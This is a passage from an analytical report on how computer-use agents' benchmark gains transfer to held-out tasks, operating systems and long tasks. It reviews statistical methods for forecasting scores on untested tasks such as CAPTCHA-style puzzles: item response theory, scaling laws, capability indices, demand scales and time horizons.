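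### Training on some programs, testing on others

Du, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ComputerSD*, ran a cleaner test. They trained two small models on OSWorld but held out whole categories of tasks, those that use the Chrome browser or several programs at once. The practised categories contained 222 tasks and the held-out ones 139. They also tested the models on WindowsAgentArena, a set of 154 Windows tasks.

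| Model and training | Practised categories | Held-out categories | WindowsAgentArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, at the start | 40.5% | 23.0% | 19.2% |
| With outcome rewards | 48.2% (+7.7) | 21.6% (−1.4) | 23.3% (+4.1) |
| With step-by-step feedback | 47.5% (+7.0) | 27.5% (+4.5) | 24.5% (+5.3) |
| EvoCUA-8B, at the start | 47.3% | 31.6% | 24.4% |
| With outcome rewards | 52.2% (+4.9) | 30.2% (−1.4) | 24.2% (−0.2) |
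| With step-by-step feedback | 55.7% (+8.4) | 35.4% (+3.8) | 27.8% (+3.4) |

With outcome rewards, the model learns only whether each attempt succeeded as a whole. Both models improved on the practised categories and did slightly worse on the held-out ones. A drop of 1.4 points is only about two tasks out of 139, so the result suggests a lack of transfer rather than harm. The first model's overall OSWorld score still rose from 33.8% to 37.9%, which could be mistaken for a general improvement without the category scores.

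The step-by-step method adds a second model that compares the screen before and after each action, judges whether the action helped, and writes advice. Du and colleagues used its judgements during training and switched the model off for the tests. Both agents also improved on the held-out categories. One possible reason is that feedback such as "that click did not open the menu" is useful in any program, whereas a reward for finishing a task may mostly reinforce one sequence of actions in one program. But the second model was itself trained on a stronger model's judgements, so some of the improvement may come from that stronger model.

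Dividing the gain on the held-out categories by the gain on the practised ones gives a rough transfer ratio:

*r* = Δ(held-out) / Δ(practised).

With outcome rewards, *r* was −0.18 for the first model and −0.29 for the second, compared with 0.64 and 0.45 with step-by-step feedback. The same two models carried over between none and nearly two thirds of their gain, depending on the training method. A forecaster who sees only a commercial model's score usually can't know which ratio is closer to that model's own.

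### From one operating system to another

With outcome rewards, the first of Du and colleagues' models improved on the Windows benchmark but not on the held-out OSWorld categories, even though Windows is a different operating system. This is probably because the Windows benchmark overlaps heavily with OSWorld. *Windows Agent Arena* (2024), which introduced the benchmark, reports that about two thirds of its tasks are OSWorld tasks with changes to such things as file paths, commands and checking scripts. Much of the test is therefore familiar to a model trained on OSWorld.

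Epoch AI, in its review of OSWorld, doubts that the benchmark's use of Linux is a serious problem, partly because training on one operating system seems to help with another. The evidence comes from an experiment in *OpenCUA* (2025), which trained agents on recordings of people using computers. A small open model scored 9.8% on OSWorld after training on 7,000 recordings from Ubuntu, and 18.5% after training on 10,000 from Ubuntu and 17,000 from Windows and macOS. The whole gain can't be attributed to the other operating systems, because the larger set also had 3,000 more Ubuntu recordings and nearly four times as many recordings in total.

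Other runs in *OpenCUA* varied the two sources separately. Raising the number of Windows and macOS recordings from 3,000 to 14,000 improved the average score by 125%, and scores rose on all three benchmarks, including OSWorld. Models trained on Ubuntu still did better on OSWorld than models trained on the other systems, but worse on the Windows tests. The choice of training system mattered less on WindowsAgentArena than on OSWorld, and *OpenCUA* attributes this to knowledge of the applications that the two benchmarks share. Training on another system therefore seems to help, but less than training on the system used in the test.

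Later results are consistent with this. *OS-Helix* (2026) reports that an agent trained on Ubuntu without any Windows data improved on WindowsAgentArena. Transfer to macOS seems to be harder. *OS-Symphony* (2026) reports that models trained mainly on Linux or Windows fail to adapt to macOS, partly because they have seen little Mac data and partly because they struggle to find the tiny coloured buttons that control its windows.

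### One agent in four vision competitions

Aggarwal and Welleck (2026) make a much bolder claim in *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists*. They entered one computer-use agent in four competitions at workshops of the 2026 European Conference on Computer Vision. The agent ran on two of Google's Gemini Flash models and used the same instructions and mouse and keyboard actions throughout. Each row below uses a different measure, so the scores can't be compared between competitions.

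| Competition | Task | Place | Agent's score | Best other entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSUN3D | Find the part of a 3D scan needed for an action, such as a drawer handle | 1st | 25.9 | 21.5 |
| MeViSv2-Text | Mark the objects in a video that fit a description | 2nd | 86.7 | 90.8 |
| DialNav | Reach a place by asking a guide for directions | 3rd | 65.3 | not given |
| VLNVerse | Reach a place described in words | 6th | 87.3 | 90.7 |

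Aggarwal and Welleck conclude that skills learned on ordinary software, such as precise clicking and exploration, carry over to these tasks. But they built a separate program for each competition, with controls suited to the task. In the video program, the agent clicked on an object, and a specialist vision model outlined it and followed it through the film. The 3D program contained two specialist models, one of them trained on the dataset the competition used. The results therefore measure the agent and these programs together.

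Another experiment by Aggarwal and Welleck casts doubt on whether mouse skills were the main reason for the success. On practice tasks from all four competitions, they compared the same model using screen controls and using typed commands. The scores differed by at most four points, and typed commands did better in two competitions. If the model does about as well without a mouse, its success probably owes more to a general understanding of images and instructions than to practice at clicking. They also don't compare the model with a version that had no computer-use training, which a test of transfer would need.

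The result is still useful to forecasters because one agent design handled four new programs without any tuning. An unfamiliar application therefore need not be a barrier if it relies on things the agent already does well. CAPTCHA designers, however, try to choose tasks that agents do badly.

### Harder tasks and unfamiliar screens

Agents have done much worse in programs that nobody adapted for them. *OSExpert* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced OSExpert-Eval, a set of 113 tasks designed to test demands that OSWorld mostly leaves out. Some combine several functions of a program that OSWorld also uses, either the image editor GIMP or one of the LibreOffice programs. Others take place in Tableau, a charting tool, or in MiniWord, a text editor that the researchers deliberately gave an unusual layout. The rest need precise movements, such as dragging an item, tracing an outline or rotating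 an object by a set angle. Most tasks take a human expert fewer than ten steps, and the agents were allowed 30.

| Tasks | Five existing agents | Researchers' agent, after exploring the program |
|---|---|---|
| Combined functions, GIMP | 0–6% | 33% |
| Combined functions, LibreOffice | 0–8% | 31% |
| Unfamiliar interface, Tableau | 0–5% | 25% |
| Unfamiliar interface, MiniWord | 0–6% | 37% |
| Precise movement, GIMP | 0–7% | 28% |
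| Precise movement, LibreOffice | 0–10% | 26% |

One of the five existing agents, GPT-5 running in the Agent S3 framework, completed well over half of OSWorld's tasks in the study by Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues, but here it completed 6% of the combined tasks in GIMP and 8% of those in LibreOffice. These scores don't measure gains, but they do limit how large the gains can have been. Because a score can't start below zero, an agent that now completes 8% of these tasks can have gained at most 8 points on them, however much it improved on OSWorld.

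Liu and colleagues were also promoting their own agent, which gave them a reason to choose tasks that existing agents fail. Their figures are good evidence that high OSWorld scores did not guarantee success on harder tasks in the same programs. They are a poor guide to what agents can do now, because the agents tested use models from 2025 or earlier and the best current ones may do much better.

The last column of the table helps explain the failures. The researchers' agent first tried out each program's menus and buttons and recorded the procedures that worked. It then attempted the tasks using Qwen3-VL-8B, a small model that had completed none of the combined tasks on its own. Knowing how a particular program works seems to account for most of the improvement on those tasks, and an agent has to learn that separately for each program. For the precise movements, the researchers also gave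 the agent a library of ready-made techniques.

Skill at single actions does not guarantee success at whole tasks. In *OpenCUA*, the general model Qwen2.5-VL-32B was about as accurate as one of the paper's own small agents on two tests of finding items on a screen, but it scored below 4% on OSWorld, while the agent scored 23.0%.

More recent agents also show a wide gap between short tasks and long ones. Tencent's *UI-Mate* (2026) describes an agent that scored 77.0% on OSWorld-Verified and 66.2% on WindowsAgentArena, but completed only 41.0% of 100 long office tasks. That was 17.7 points more than the model Tencent started from, so the training helped with long tasks. However, Tencent deliberately included everyday office work in the training, so this result doesn't test whether gains transfer to kinds of task the agent hasn't practised.

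For 33 of the 100 tasks, Tencent also gave the agent a recording of a successful attempt at the same task, and its success rate on those tasks rose from 17.2% to 35.4%. A large improvement is unsurprising, because such a recording nearly gives away the answer, but the agent still failed almost two thirds of the time.

### How far gains have carried over

The strongest evidence is for transfer between operating systems when many of the programs and tasks stay the same. There is also fair evidence that practice on websites helps on desktops and phones that the agent already knows. Between different programs on one operating system, gains may carry over partly or not at all, depending on the training method. On tasks that involve complicated combinations of functions, unusual layouts or precise movements, the 2025 agents scored so low that large gains on OSWorld can have brought only small gains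 on these tasks.

These results seem to fit a mixture of Epoch's two explanations. Not every way of training improved Du and colleagues' models on the held-out categories, as it should have if a single ability governed everything. But Windows and macOS recordings did help on Ubuntu, which would not have happened if abilities were entirely separate. Agents seem to apply some skills across tasks, perhaps including noticing that an action has failed, and to learn many others one program at a time.

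None of these experiments started with a model known never to have seen the new type of task, so they can't measure transfer to a completely new one. If Du and colleagues' ratios held for larger models, a 30-point rise on practised tasks would bring a gain of between zero and about 19 points on a held-out category. The range should be wider for an untested type of task, because the held-out categories came from the same benchmark as the practised tasks.

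## How is an untested score estimated from measured ones?

A forecaster can try to estimate an agent's score on an untested kind of task from its scores on other tasks. The usual starting point is item response theory, a statistical framework that explains people's answers to test questions by each person's ability and each question's difficulty. AI researchers apply it to models instead of people and, often, to whole benchmarks instead of single questions.

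### Ability, difficulty and loading

In the simplest version, each model has one number for its ability, *A*. Ability is latent, which means that researchers can't observe it and have to infer it from many scores. Each benchmark or task family has two numbers. Its difficulty, *D*, is how much ability it demands, and its loading, λ, is how strongly its score responds to ability. The expected score is

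*t* = S(λ(*A* − *D*)), where S(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˣ).

S is the logistic curve, which is steep in the middle and nearly flat at the bottom and top. When ability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%.

Suppose an agent's ability rises from 0 to 1 between two versions. On a measured benchmark with difficulty 0 and loading 1, its score rises from 50% to 73%. The other rows show what the formula gives for four possible untested tasks.

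| Task | Difficulty | Loading | Old version | New version | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured benchmark | 0 | 1 | 50% | 73% | 23 points |
| Untested task | 1 | 1 | 27% | 50% | 23 points |
| Untested task | 4 | 1 | 1.8% | 4.7% | 3 points |
| Untested task | 1 | 3 | 4.7% | 50% | 45 points |
| Untested task | 1 | 0.2 | 45% | 50% | 5 points |

All four untested tasks are consistent with the measured gain of 23 points. The benchmark scores show how much ability has changed, but not the difficulty or loading of a task outside the benchmark. The forecaster needs both of those numbers to tell whether the gain on such a task would be 3 points or 45.

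The formula also explains why gains in percentage points are a poor guide. Rearranged, it reads

ln(*t*/(1 − *t*)) = λ(*A* − *D*),

where *t*/(1 − *t*) is the odds of success. With a loading of 1, each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds by about 2.7, whatever the difficulty. If the odds start even, that is worth 23 points. If they start at 1 to 55, as they do for a task of difficulty 4, it is worth only 3.

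If we give OSWorld a difficulty of 0 and a loading of 1, and generously attribute the whole rise in its top score from 12% to 86% to ability, then ability rose from about −2.0 to 1.8. The top score on a task with the same loading and a difficulty of 2 would have risen from about 2% to 45%. If the difficulty were 5, the score would still be only about 4%, even though OSWorld's gain is one of the largest in the field.

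As long as every loading is positive, the one-ability formula also predicts that the agent with more ability will score higher on every task. If one agent leads on office work and another on visual puzzles, then under the formula one of those results must be an error.

### Empty cells and empty columns

The known results can be arranged in a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Most of the table is empty because few models have been tested on every benchmark.

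Sometimes a cell is empty but its column contains other scores. Suppose model P scored 50% on benchmark X and 27% on benchmark Y, and both benchmarks have a loading of 1. Then Y is one unit harder than X. Model Q took only Y and scored 50%, so its ability is one unit above P's, and it should score 73% on X. We can estimate this missing score because P took both benchmarks.

If the whole column is empty, there are no results from which to estimate the new task's difficulty or loading, and collecting more scores in other columns doesn't help.

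A task type that OSWorld leaves out can be either an empty cell or an empty column. If somebody has tested several older agents on slider puzzles, a newer agent's score on them is an empty cell. If nobody has tested any agent on a new puzzle design, the whole column is empty. One result would not be enough to determine both missing numbers. If an old agent scores 5% on the puzzle and ability rises by one unit, the new agent should score 13% if the loading is 1 and 51% if it is 3. Most published evidence on accuracy is about filling cells, so it matters which scores on the target task each method had access to.

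### Observational scaling laws

Scaling laws are formulas that relate a model's performance to the computing power used to train it. They normally apply to one family of models, which a developer trains in the same way at several sizes. A family often has only three to five members, which is too few for a reliable forecast. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, found a way to use many families at once.

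They first collected results for 77 open models from 21 families on standard tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming. Principal component analysis reduced these results to three weighted totals, which together captured about 97% of the variation between models. The first alone captured nearly 80%. Ruan and colleagues treat the totals as three abilities, which they describe as general, reasoning and programming ability. They then fit a curve for the target task,

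*t* = S(λ₁*A*₁ + λ₂*A*₂ + λ₃*A*₃ + α).

The constant α does the work of difficulty, since a lower value means a harder task. Families differ only in how efficiently they turn computing power into ability. Within each family, the first ability rose almost in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute, with an R² above 0.9. (R² is the share of the variation that a prediction accounts for, so 1 is perfect.)

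To test the method, Ruan and colleagues usually fitted the curve to 47 models with relatively little training compute, then predicted the scores of 30 models with more. The tasks included unscrambling words and subtracting three-digit numbers, which some researchers had called unpredictable because models seemed to jump suddenly from failure to success. The three abilities predicted these jumps much better than training compute did. Ruan and colleagues also published their formulas in May 2024 and checked them against 20 newer models that September. They report that the predictions held up, including for Llama 3.1 405B, which was then among the most capable open models.

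Ruan and colleagues' test on agents is the closest to this report's question. AgentBench and AgentBoard are collections of tasks in which a model has to act over many rounds. For each collection, they set aside the best 10% of models and fitted the curve to the rest. The curve accurately predicted the scores of GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench and of GPT-4 on AgentBoard, although these models did much better than any used in the fit. Programming scores had a large weight in both predictions.

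This shows that scores on ordinary question-and-answer tests can predict how a stronger model will do as an agent. But the evidence covers only three scores, all of them empty cells. AgentBench and AgentBoard already had scores from weaker models, which supplied the loadings and the constant.

The method doesn't need scores from every model, however. In a test on mathematics problems, Ruan and colleagues chose 12 of the 47 models to be as informative as possible, and these gave about the same overall accuracy as the full set. They suggest that 10 to 20 models are enough to make predictions for a new benchmark. Testing that many computer-use agents could still be expensive, and it is possible only once the new task exists.

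### The Rosetta Stone model and the Epoch Capabilities Index

Ruan and colleagues needed nearly complete results for every model. Ho, Denain and colleagues at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind removed that requirement in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). They used a single ability per model again and fitted the basic formula, *t* = S(λ(*A* − *D*)), to 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 benchmarks, including OSWorld. Only about 19% of the possible model-benchmark pairs had a score. The fitting software starts every ability and difficulty at 0 and every loading at 1, then adjusts them all together to bring the predicted scores close to the measured ones.

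The scores alone can't determine the scale. Adding 10 to every ability and difficulty changes no prediction, and neither does doubling them all while halving the loadings. Ho and colleagues therefore fixed the WinoGrande benchmark, a set of sentence puzzles, at difficulty 0 and loading 1. On that scale, GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

The model's predictions had an average R² of 0.71 on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 on those with more than 40. Ho and colleagues fitted the model to these same scores, so the figures measure how well one ability summarises known results. Accuracy would probably be lower on scores left out of the fit.

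Some of the errors follow a pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. Ho and colleagues see this as weak evidence that developers concentrate on different things. A forecast based on a model's general ability is therefore likely to be too high for an untested visual task if the developer has put most of its effort into coding.

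The estimates are also least reliable for the hardest benchmarks. When every model scores near zero, all the results lie on the flat bottom of the curve, where very different curves look alike. Suppose all the models so far have an ability of 0 and score 1.8%. A task with difficulty 4 and loading 1 fits that result, and so does a task with difficulty 2 and loading 2. If ability rises to 2, the score will be 12% on the first task and 50% on the second. Ho and colleagues think their model probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason. The same problem would affect the unusual layouts and precise movements on which 2025 agents scored between 0% and 10%, so those low scores are not proof that progress will be slow.

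Ho and colleagues also tested whether their method could forecast later models. The ability of the leading models had been rising by about 0.55 units a year. Extending that trend from September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the next year's models, probably because developers then introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Ho and colleagues chose that date as a hard case, so the small error is encouraging. But the forecast was of general ability, and converting it into a score on a particular benchmark also requires that benchmark's difficulty and loading. If a benchmark depends on several abilities, Ho and colleagues suggest that extending the trend in its own scores may work better.

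Epoch uses the same statistical model, with regularly updated data, for its Epoch Capabilities Index. It sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150. An AI model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get an index value. Epoch also publishes a curve for each benchmark that shows the expected score at each index value. These curves make it easy to estimate missing scores, but a benchmark with no results has no curve.

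Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low general index despite being very capable in its own field. It partly addresses this by publishing separate indices for particular fields. For example, a model with a mathematics index of 160 and a general index of 155 does mathematics as well as Epoch would expect from a model with a general index of 160. A field index would help estimate a score on an untested task that closely resembles measured ones, but Epoch needs at least two benchmarks in the field to calculate it.

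### Structured capabilities

Both methods leave some doubt about what the estimated abilities are. Kearns (2025) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford master's thesis, that the main component in studies like Ruan and colleagues' mostly reflects model size. Principal component analysis also makes no allowance for measurement error, so if a benchmark has confusing instructions, their effect on scores ends up in the ability estimates.

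Kearns's structured capabilities model deals with the two problems separately. Each ability depends partly on the model's size, as in

*Aₖ* = *wₖ* ln(*n*) + error,

where *n* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and *wₖ* is how much size contributes to ability *k*. Each benchmark then has its own loadings on the abilities and its own error term, which can absorb effects such as confusing instructions. Kearns also allows for guessing. On a question with two options, a model that knows nothing still scores about 50%, so he has the curve start at the guessing rate instead of at zero.

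Kearns had unusually complete data, with results for 4,395 open models on 19 groups of language tasks from the BIG-Bench Hard collection. The tasks include detecting sarcasm and working out which shape a piece of drawing code produces. He left out each group in turn and estimated five abilities for each model from the other 18. He then used the lowest 80% of scores on the omitted group to estimate how scores depend on those abilities, and predicted the highest 20%.

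The table gives the mean squared error of these predictions for a few of the groups and for all 19 together. Lower is better. The errors are on a transformed scale, so we can't read them as percentage points.

| Group left out | Structured capabilities | Observational scaling laws | Model size only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penguins in a table | 0.08 | 0.09 | 1.11 |
| Geometric shapes | 0.37 | 0.47 | 1.28 |
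| Object counting | 0.66 | 0.47 | 0.78 |
| Web of lies | 4.84 | 5.50 | 7.08 |
| Temporal sequences | 5.88 | 10.09 | 25.29 |
| Average of all 19 | 1.16 | 1.47 | 3.56 |

Both methods that use other benchmark scores did much better than model size alone. It is less clear that structured capabilities improve on observational scaling laws. Structured capabilities had the smaller error on 12 of the 19 groups, but the difference in average error was far from statistically significant (*p* = 0.64). About 70% of that difference comes from one group, temporal sequences. Without it, the average errors would be 0.89 and 0.99.

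Prediction accuracy varies much more between groups than between the two methods. Either method predicts "Penguins in a table", which involves looking up facts in a list, about 60 times more accurately than "Web of lies", which tests reasoning about who is telling the truth. The penguin task closely resembles another group, which asks about coloured objects, and scores on the two have a correlation of 0.93. "Web of lies" is much less like the rest, and its correlation with one group is only 0.11. The largest errors are therefore likely on tasks that do not closely resemble any of the measured ones.

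Kearns's test is harder than filling in a random cell because he predicts the best models' scores from those of weaker models. But it doesn't test prediction for a column with no scores, because he used results from about 3,500 models to find out how scores on each left-out group depend on ability.

### One ability or four

Even if a single ability explains most scores today, it may not do so for the next generation of models. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) examines how strongly scores on four tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming correlated at different times. A single component accounted for 92% of the variation among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, but 64% among four models from September 2024 onwards, when reasoning models arrived.

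Krakauer acknowledges that four models are too few to establish a change. But the possibility is serious for forecasters, because loadings estimated from older models are only useful if newer models improve in a similar way. A new training method that improves mathematics much more than general knowledge would make those loadings out of date.

An extension of the Epoch index from September 2026 replaces the single ability with four. Its expected score for each benchmark is

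*t* = *g* + (1 − *g*) S(λ₁*A*₁ + λ₂*A*₂ + λ₃*A*₃ + λ₄*A*₄ − *D*),

where *g* is the score from guessing. Its developers named each ability after the benchmarks that depend on it most:

| Ability | Benchmarks that depend on it most |
|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | Abstract and visual puzzles, such as ARC-AGI and the visual physics test VPCT |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Specialist questions in chemistry, biology and other sciences, and hard mathematics |
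| Agentic capabilities | Long pieces of work, such as the software tasks in SWE-Bench Pro |
| Legacy question answering | Older question-and-answer tests |

The separation between agentic work and visual puzzles matters for CAPTCHAs, many of which are visual puzzles on a web page. Suppose an agent's agentic ability rises from 0 to 1 while its ability at visual puzzles stays at 0. On a benchmark that depends only on agentic ability, with a loading of 1 and a difficulty of 0, its score rises from 50% to 73%. On a puzzle of the same difficulty, with a loading of 1 on visual ability and 0.2 on agentic ability, its score rises from 50% to only 55%. The one-ability model could match these figures by giving the puzzle a loading of 0.2, but it would then predict only small gains on the puzzle for every agent. Suppose a second agent's visual ability rises from 0 to 1 while its agentic ability stays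 at 0. Its score rises from 50% to 73% on the puzzle and stays at 50% on the benchmark. The one-ability model can't represent this, because an unchanged benchmark score would mean unchanged ability and so no gain on the puzzle.

The developers checked the model by leaving out scores one at a time and measuring how much probability it gave to the correct value. The sum of the log probabilities was about 1,000 higher for the four-ability version than for a one-ability version, with a standard error of 33. This is strong evidence that four abilities describe the scores better than one, but it doesn't show how many percentage points a typical prediction is off by. The check also tested only the prediction of single missing scores, since the other scores in each column stayed in the data.

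The main weakness is a shortage of data. Only 6% of the cells in the table have a score, and the average model has about six scores. At first, the calculation produced different sets of abilities in different runs. To get one answer, the developers had to add assumptions, including that a new release in a family of models is probably better than the one before. Even then, four of the ten runs gave different estimates from the rest for the agentic ability of 18 older or smaller models.

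If nobody has tested a new model on visual puzzles, part of its estimated improvement at them comes from the assumption that new models improve, which is a problem for forecasters. The developers acknowledge a similar problem with the ability measured by older question-and-answer tests. They left that ability out of their forecasts because no leading current model had been tested on the eight benchmarks that define it most clearly.

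The formula also lets a strong ability make up for a weak one, which may be wrong for tasks with several necessary parts. Suppose a puzzle requires the agent to find a gap in a picture and then drag a piece into it. The agent's dragging ability is two units above what the puzzle needs, and its visual ability is two units below. If we add the abilities with equal loadings, the surplus and the shortfall cancel out and the expected score is 50%. But if the agent must succeed at both parts, and the two are independent, we should multiply the chances of success, 88% and 12%, which gives an expected score of about 10%. The developers tried a version that multiplies, but their calculation did not converge.

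### When a task has no scores at all

For a task with no scores, a forecaster could use the difficulties and loadings of existing benchmarks to calculate a range of possible scores. If the known difficulties ran from 0 to 4 and every loading were 1, a rise in ability from 0 to 1 would raise the score by between 3 and about 24 points. If the loadings varied too, the range would be wider. This range reflects the uncertainty in the forecast, but it is only right if the new task is typical of the existing set.

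CAPTCHAs are unlikely to be typical of Epoch's benchmarks. Their designers choose tasks that are hard for programs, while Epoch looks for benchmarks that are economically valuable, widely used and not yet too easy for models. A range based on Epoch's benchmarks could therefore fail to include a CAPTCHA's true difficulty.

Forecasters can't get a model's missing score from human success rates either. In the data for the four-ability model, three volunteers answered almost every question correctly on VPCT, the visual physics test, while highly educated people scored 22% on hard science questions outside their own field, below the 25% expected from guessing. Many models do better on the science questions than on VPCT, so ranking the two tests by how hard people find them would give the wrong order for those models.

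Another problem is that the methods identify abilities by looking for differences between models. The ADeLe Team, a research group that advocates a different approach, points out that if nearly all the models of a generation lack an ability, it explains none of the differences between them, so the analysis won't detect it. The same happens if they all have it. Suppose that no current agent can follow a moving target with the mouse. The methods would not identify this ability, however many scores they used, and would not predict the agents' failures on the first puzzle that required it.

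### Rating a task's demands in advance

The ADeLe Team instead finds out what a new task requires by examining the task itself. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature* in 2026) describes the method, which uses 18 written scales for demands such as logical reasoning, attention and knowledge of particular subjects. Each scale has six levels, from 0 (no demand) to "5+", with a description and example questions for every level. An AI model rates each question on every scale, and the researchers checked these ratings against people's.

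Zhou and colleagues rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in this way and ran 15 language models on them. For each model and each scale, they plotted how often the model succeeded at each level of demand, and used these curves to summarise its abilities. This gives each question a demand profile and each model an ability profile on the same scales. In their example, a system has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question has demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The system will probably fail, because the question demands level 4 on the second scale and the system's ability there is only 2.

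Task ratings supply much of the information that the ability models lack about a task with no scores. Somebody can rate a new task before any AI model attempts it. The ratings also don't depend on which other AI models are in the data, whereas values on the Epoch index can shift when new models and benchmarks are added.

Zhou and colleagues trained a separate program for each model to estimate that model's chance of answering a question correctly. Each program learned from the demand ratings and the model's past results. They tested the programs on new questions from familiar tasks and on whole tasks left out of the training. They measured accuracy by AUROC, the probability that a question the model got right received a higher estimate than one it got wrong. AUROC is 0.5 for random estimates and 1 for perfect ones.

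| Language model | New questions from familiar tasks | Questions from unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.78 | 0.73 |

Across all 15 models, accuracy on unfamiliar tasks ranged from 0.73 to 0.85, on average only about 0.03 lower than on familiar tasks. Zhou and colleagues also report that demand ratings predicted success better than programs that worked directly from the question text, especially on unfamiliar tasks. These results are the most relevant in this section to estimating scores on a task with no results yet, because the predictions used no results from the target task.

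However, AUROC measures only whether a program puts questions in the right order. Suppose it estimates a 90% chance of success on every question that a model gets right and 80% on every question it gets wrong. Its AUROC is 1, the highest possible. But if the model gets 40% of the questions right, the average estimate is 84%, more than double the true score. A high AUROC is therefore good evidence that the method can rank tasks by their difficulty for a model, but it can't show that a forecast of the model's overall success rate is accurate.

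The experiment also used language models answering questions, while working on a screen makes other demands on an agent, such as finding small objects in a picture or dragging them precisely. A version for computer use would need scales for such demands and results from agents at each level of those scales. If the measured tasks only require a drag to within 50 pixels and a puzzle requires one to within 5, a rating can show that the puzzle is more demanding, but the forecaster has no data on how agents perform at that level. Because the scales draw on human psychology, they may also miss things that people do easily and agents find difficult. The ADeLe Team says the method can be extended beyond language models, and notes that much stronger models and agents have appeared since it published the first version in March 2025.

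One of the 18 scales, volume, already applies to almost any task. It rates roughly how long the task would take a person. The ADeLe Team found that volume strongly predicts success, but argues that it works much better combined with the other scales than alone.

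## Can task length link short tasks to long ones?

Length is one demand of a task that a forecaster can measure before any agent tries it, by timing a person doing it. If length were the main reason tasks are hard for agents, a forecaster could predict results on two-hour tasks from results on two-minute tasks alone.

### The time-horizon model

An agent's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. METR models the agent's chance of success on a task as

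*p* = S(β log₂(*h* / *t*)),

where *h* is the agent's horizon, *t* is the time a person needs for the task, and S is the logistic curve. The slope β determines how fast success falls as tasks get longer.

When a task is exactly as long as the horizon, the logarithm is 0 and the chance of success is 50%. Each doubling of the task's length divides the odds of success by *e*^β, which is about 1.8 if β is 0.6. At that value, an agent with a 16-minute horizon would have a 65% chance of success on an 8-minute task, 35% on a 32-minute task and 23% on a 64-minute task.

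This is the one-ability formula, with log₂ *h* as the ability, log₂ *t* as the difficulty and β as the loading. A forecaster can measure the difficulty of an untested task by timing a person on it, but still has to take the loading from other tasks.

Even among software tasks of similar length, a model's success depends a great deal on other factors. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes on software tasks. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeds every time on about a third, fails every time on another third, and has mixed results on the rest.

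### Horizons in software and in computer use

METR first measured time horizons on software and research tasks, where they had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025), METR looked for the same trend in published scores on nine other benchmarks, including OSWorld.

Some of these benchmarks had separate scores for easy and hard tasks, which let METR estimate both the horizon and β. OSWorld had only overall scores, so METR assumed that β was 0.6, roughly the average on its software tasks. It then searched for the horizon at which the predicted average score across OSWorld's task lengths matched each agent's actual score.

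In software, science questions and mathematics contests, the best models had horizons of 50 to more than 200 minutes, which were doubling every two to six months. Horizons in visual computer use (OSWorld and WebArena) were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate, about two years behind.

Horizons therefore grew at a similar rate in these domains but differed in length. Suppose an agent has a 100-minute horizon on software tasks and a forecaster assumes the same horizon for desktop work. With a β of 0.6, the forecast success rate on two-minute desktop tasks is 97%. If the agent's real desktop horizon is fifty times shorter, it completes only half of them. Growth was slower in self-driving, where Tesla's system was doubling its horizon only about every 20 months.

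METR warns that its estimate for computer use is very uncertain, because it had to assume how steeply success falls as tasks get longer (β) and OSWorld was the only computer-use benchmark with usable data. It also suspects that benchmarks are easier for AI than real work, since developers can easily run and score benchmark tasks and train on similar ones. It had too few domains with short time horizons to tell whether they would catch up with the others or stall.

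The cause of the short horizons was also unclear. METR suggests poor tools as one explanation, because inaccurate clicking was the most common fault in the failures that OSWorld's developers examined in 2024. But WebArena's agents also had short horizons, even though they could read a page's underlying structure as text.

METR's current tracker doesn't settle this question, because its tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and it has no updated horizon for computer use. Testing the formula directly requires agents' scores on long computer tasks as well as short ones.

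### A benchmark of long tasks

*OSWorld 2.0* (Yuan, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) provides those scores. It is a separate benchmark from OSWorld, with 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, and about 70% of them take more than an hour. The tasks use desktop programs and 31 websites that the researchers host themselves, partly because real sites can block automated visitors.

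One task is to claim a user's costs for a conference trip. The agent has to read the reimbursement rules, find receipts in an email account and check them against bank records. The user's employee number appears only in an earlier claim. In one run, an agent worked for 493 steps across five applications and submitted the claim. However, it got the location for a daily allowance wrong and left some images out of the attachments.

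That run earned a partial score of 0.76 but counted as a failure in the binary score. Tasks have an average of about 27 checkpoints with different weights, and an agent completes a task only if it passes all of them. Most checks are ordinary scripts, and AI judges contribute about 12% of the total score.

Claude Opus 4.8 did best in the June 2026 results, with a binary score of 20.6% and a partial score of 54.8%. GPT-5.5 scored 13.0% and 49.5%. Both agents could send several actions at once and had a limit of 500 steps. The step limit can affect scores a lot. On Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.7, sending one action at a time, completed 4.6% of tasks within 150 steps and 13.9% within 500.

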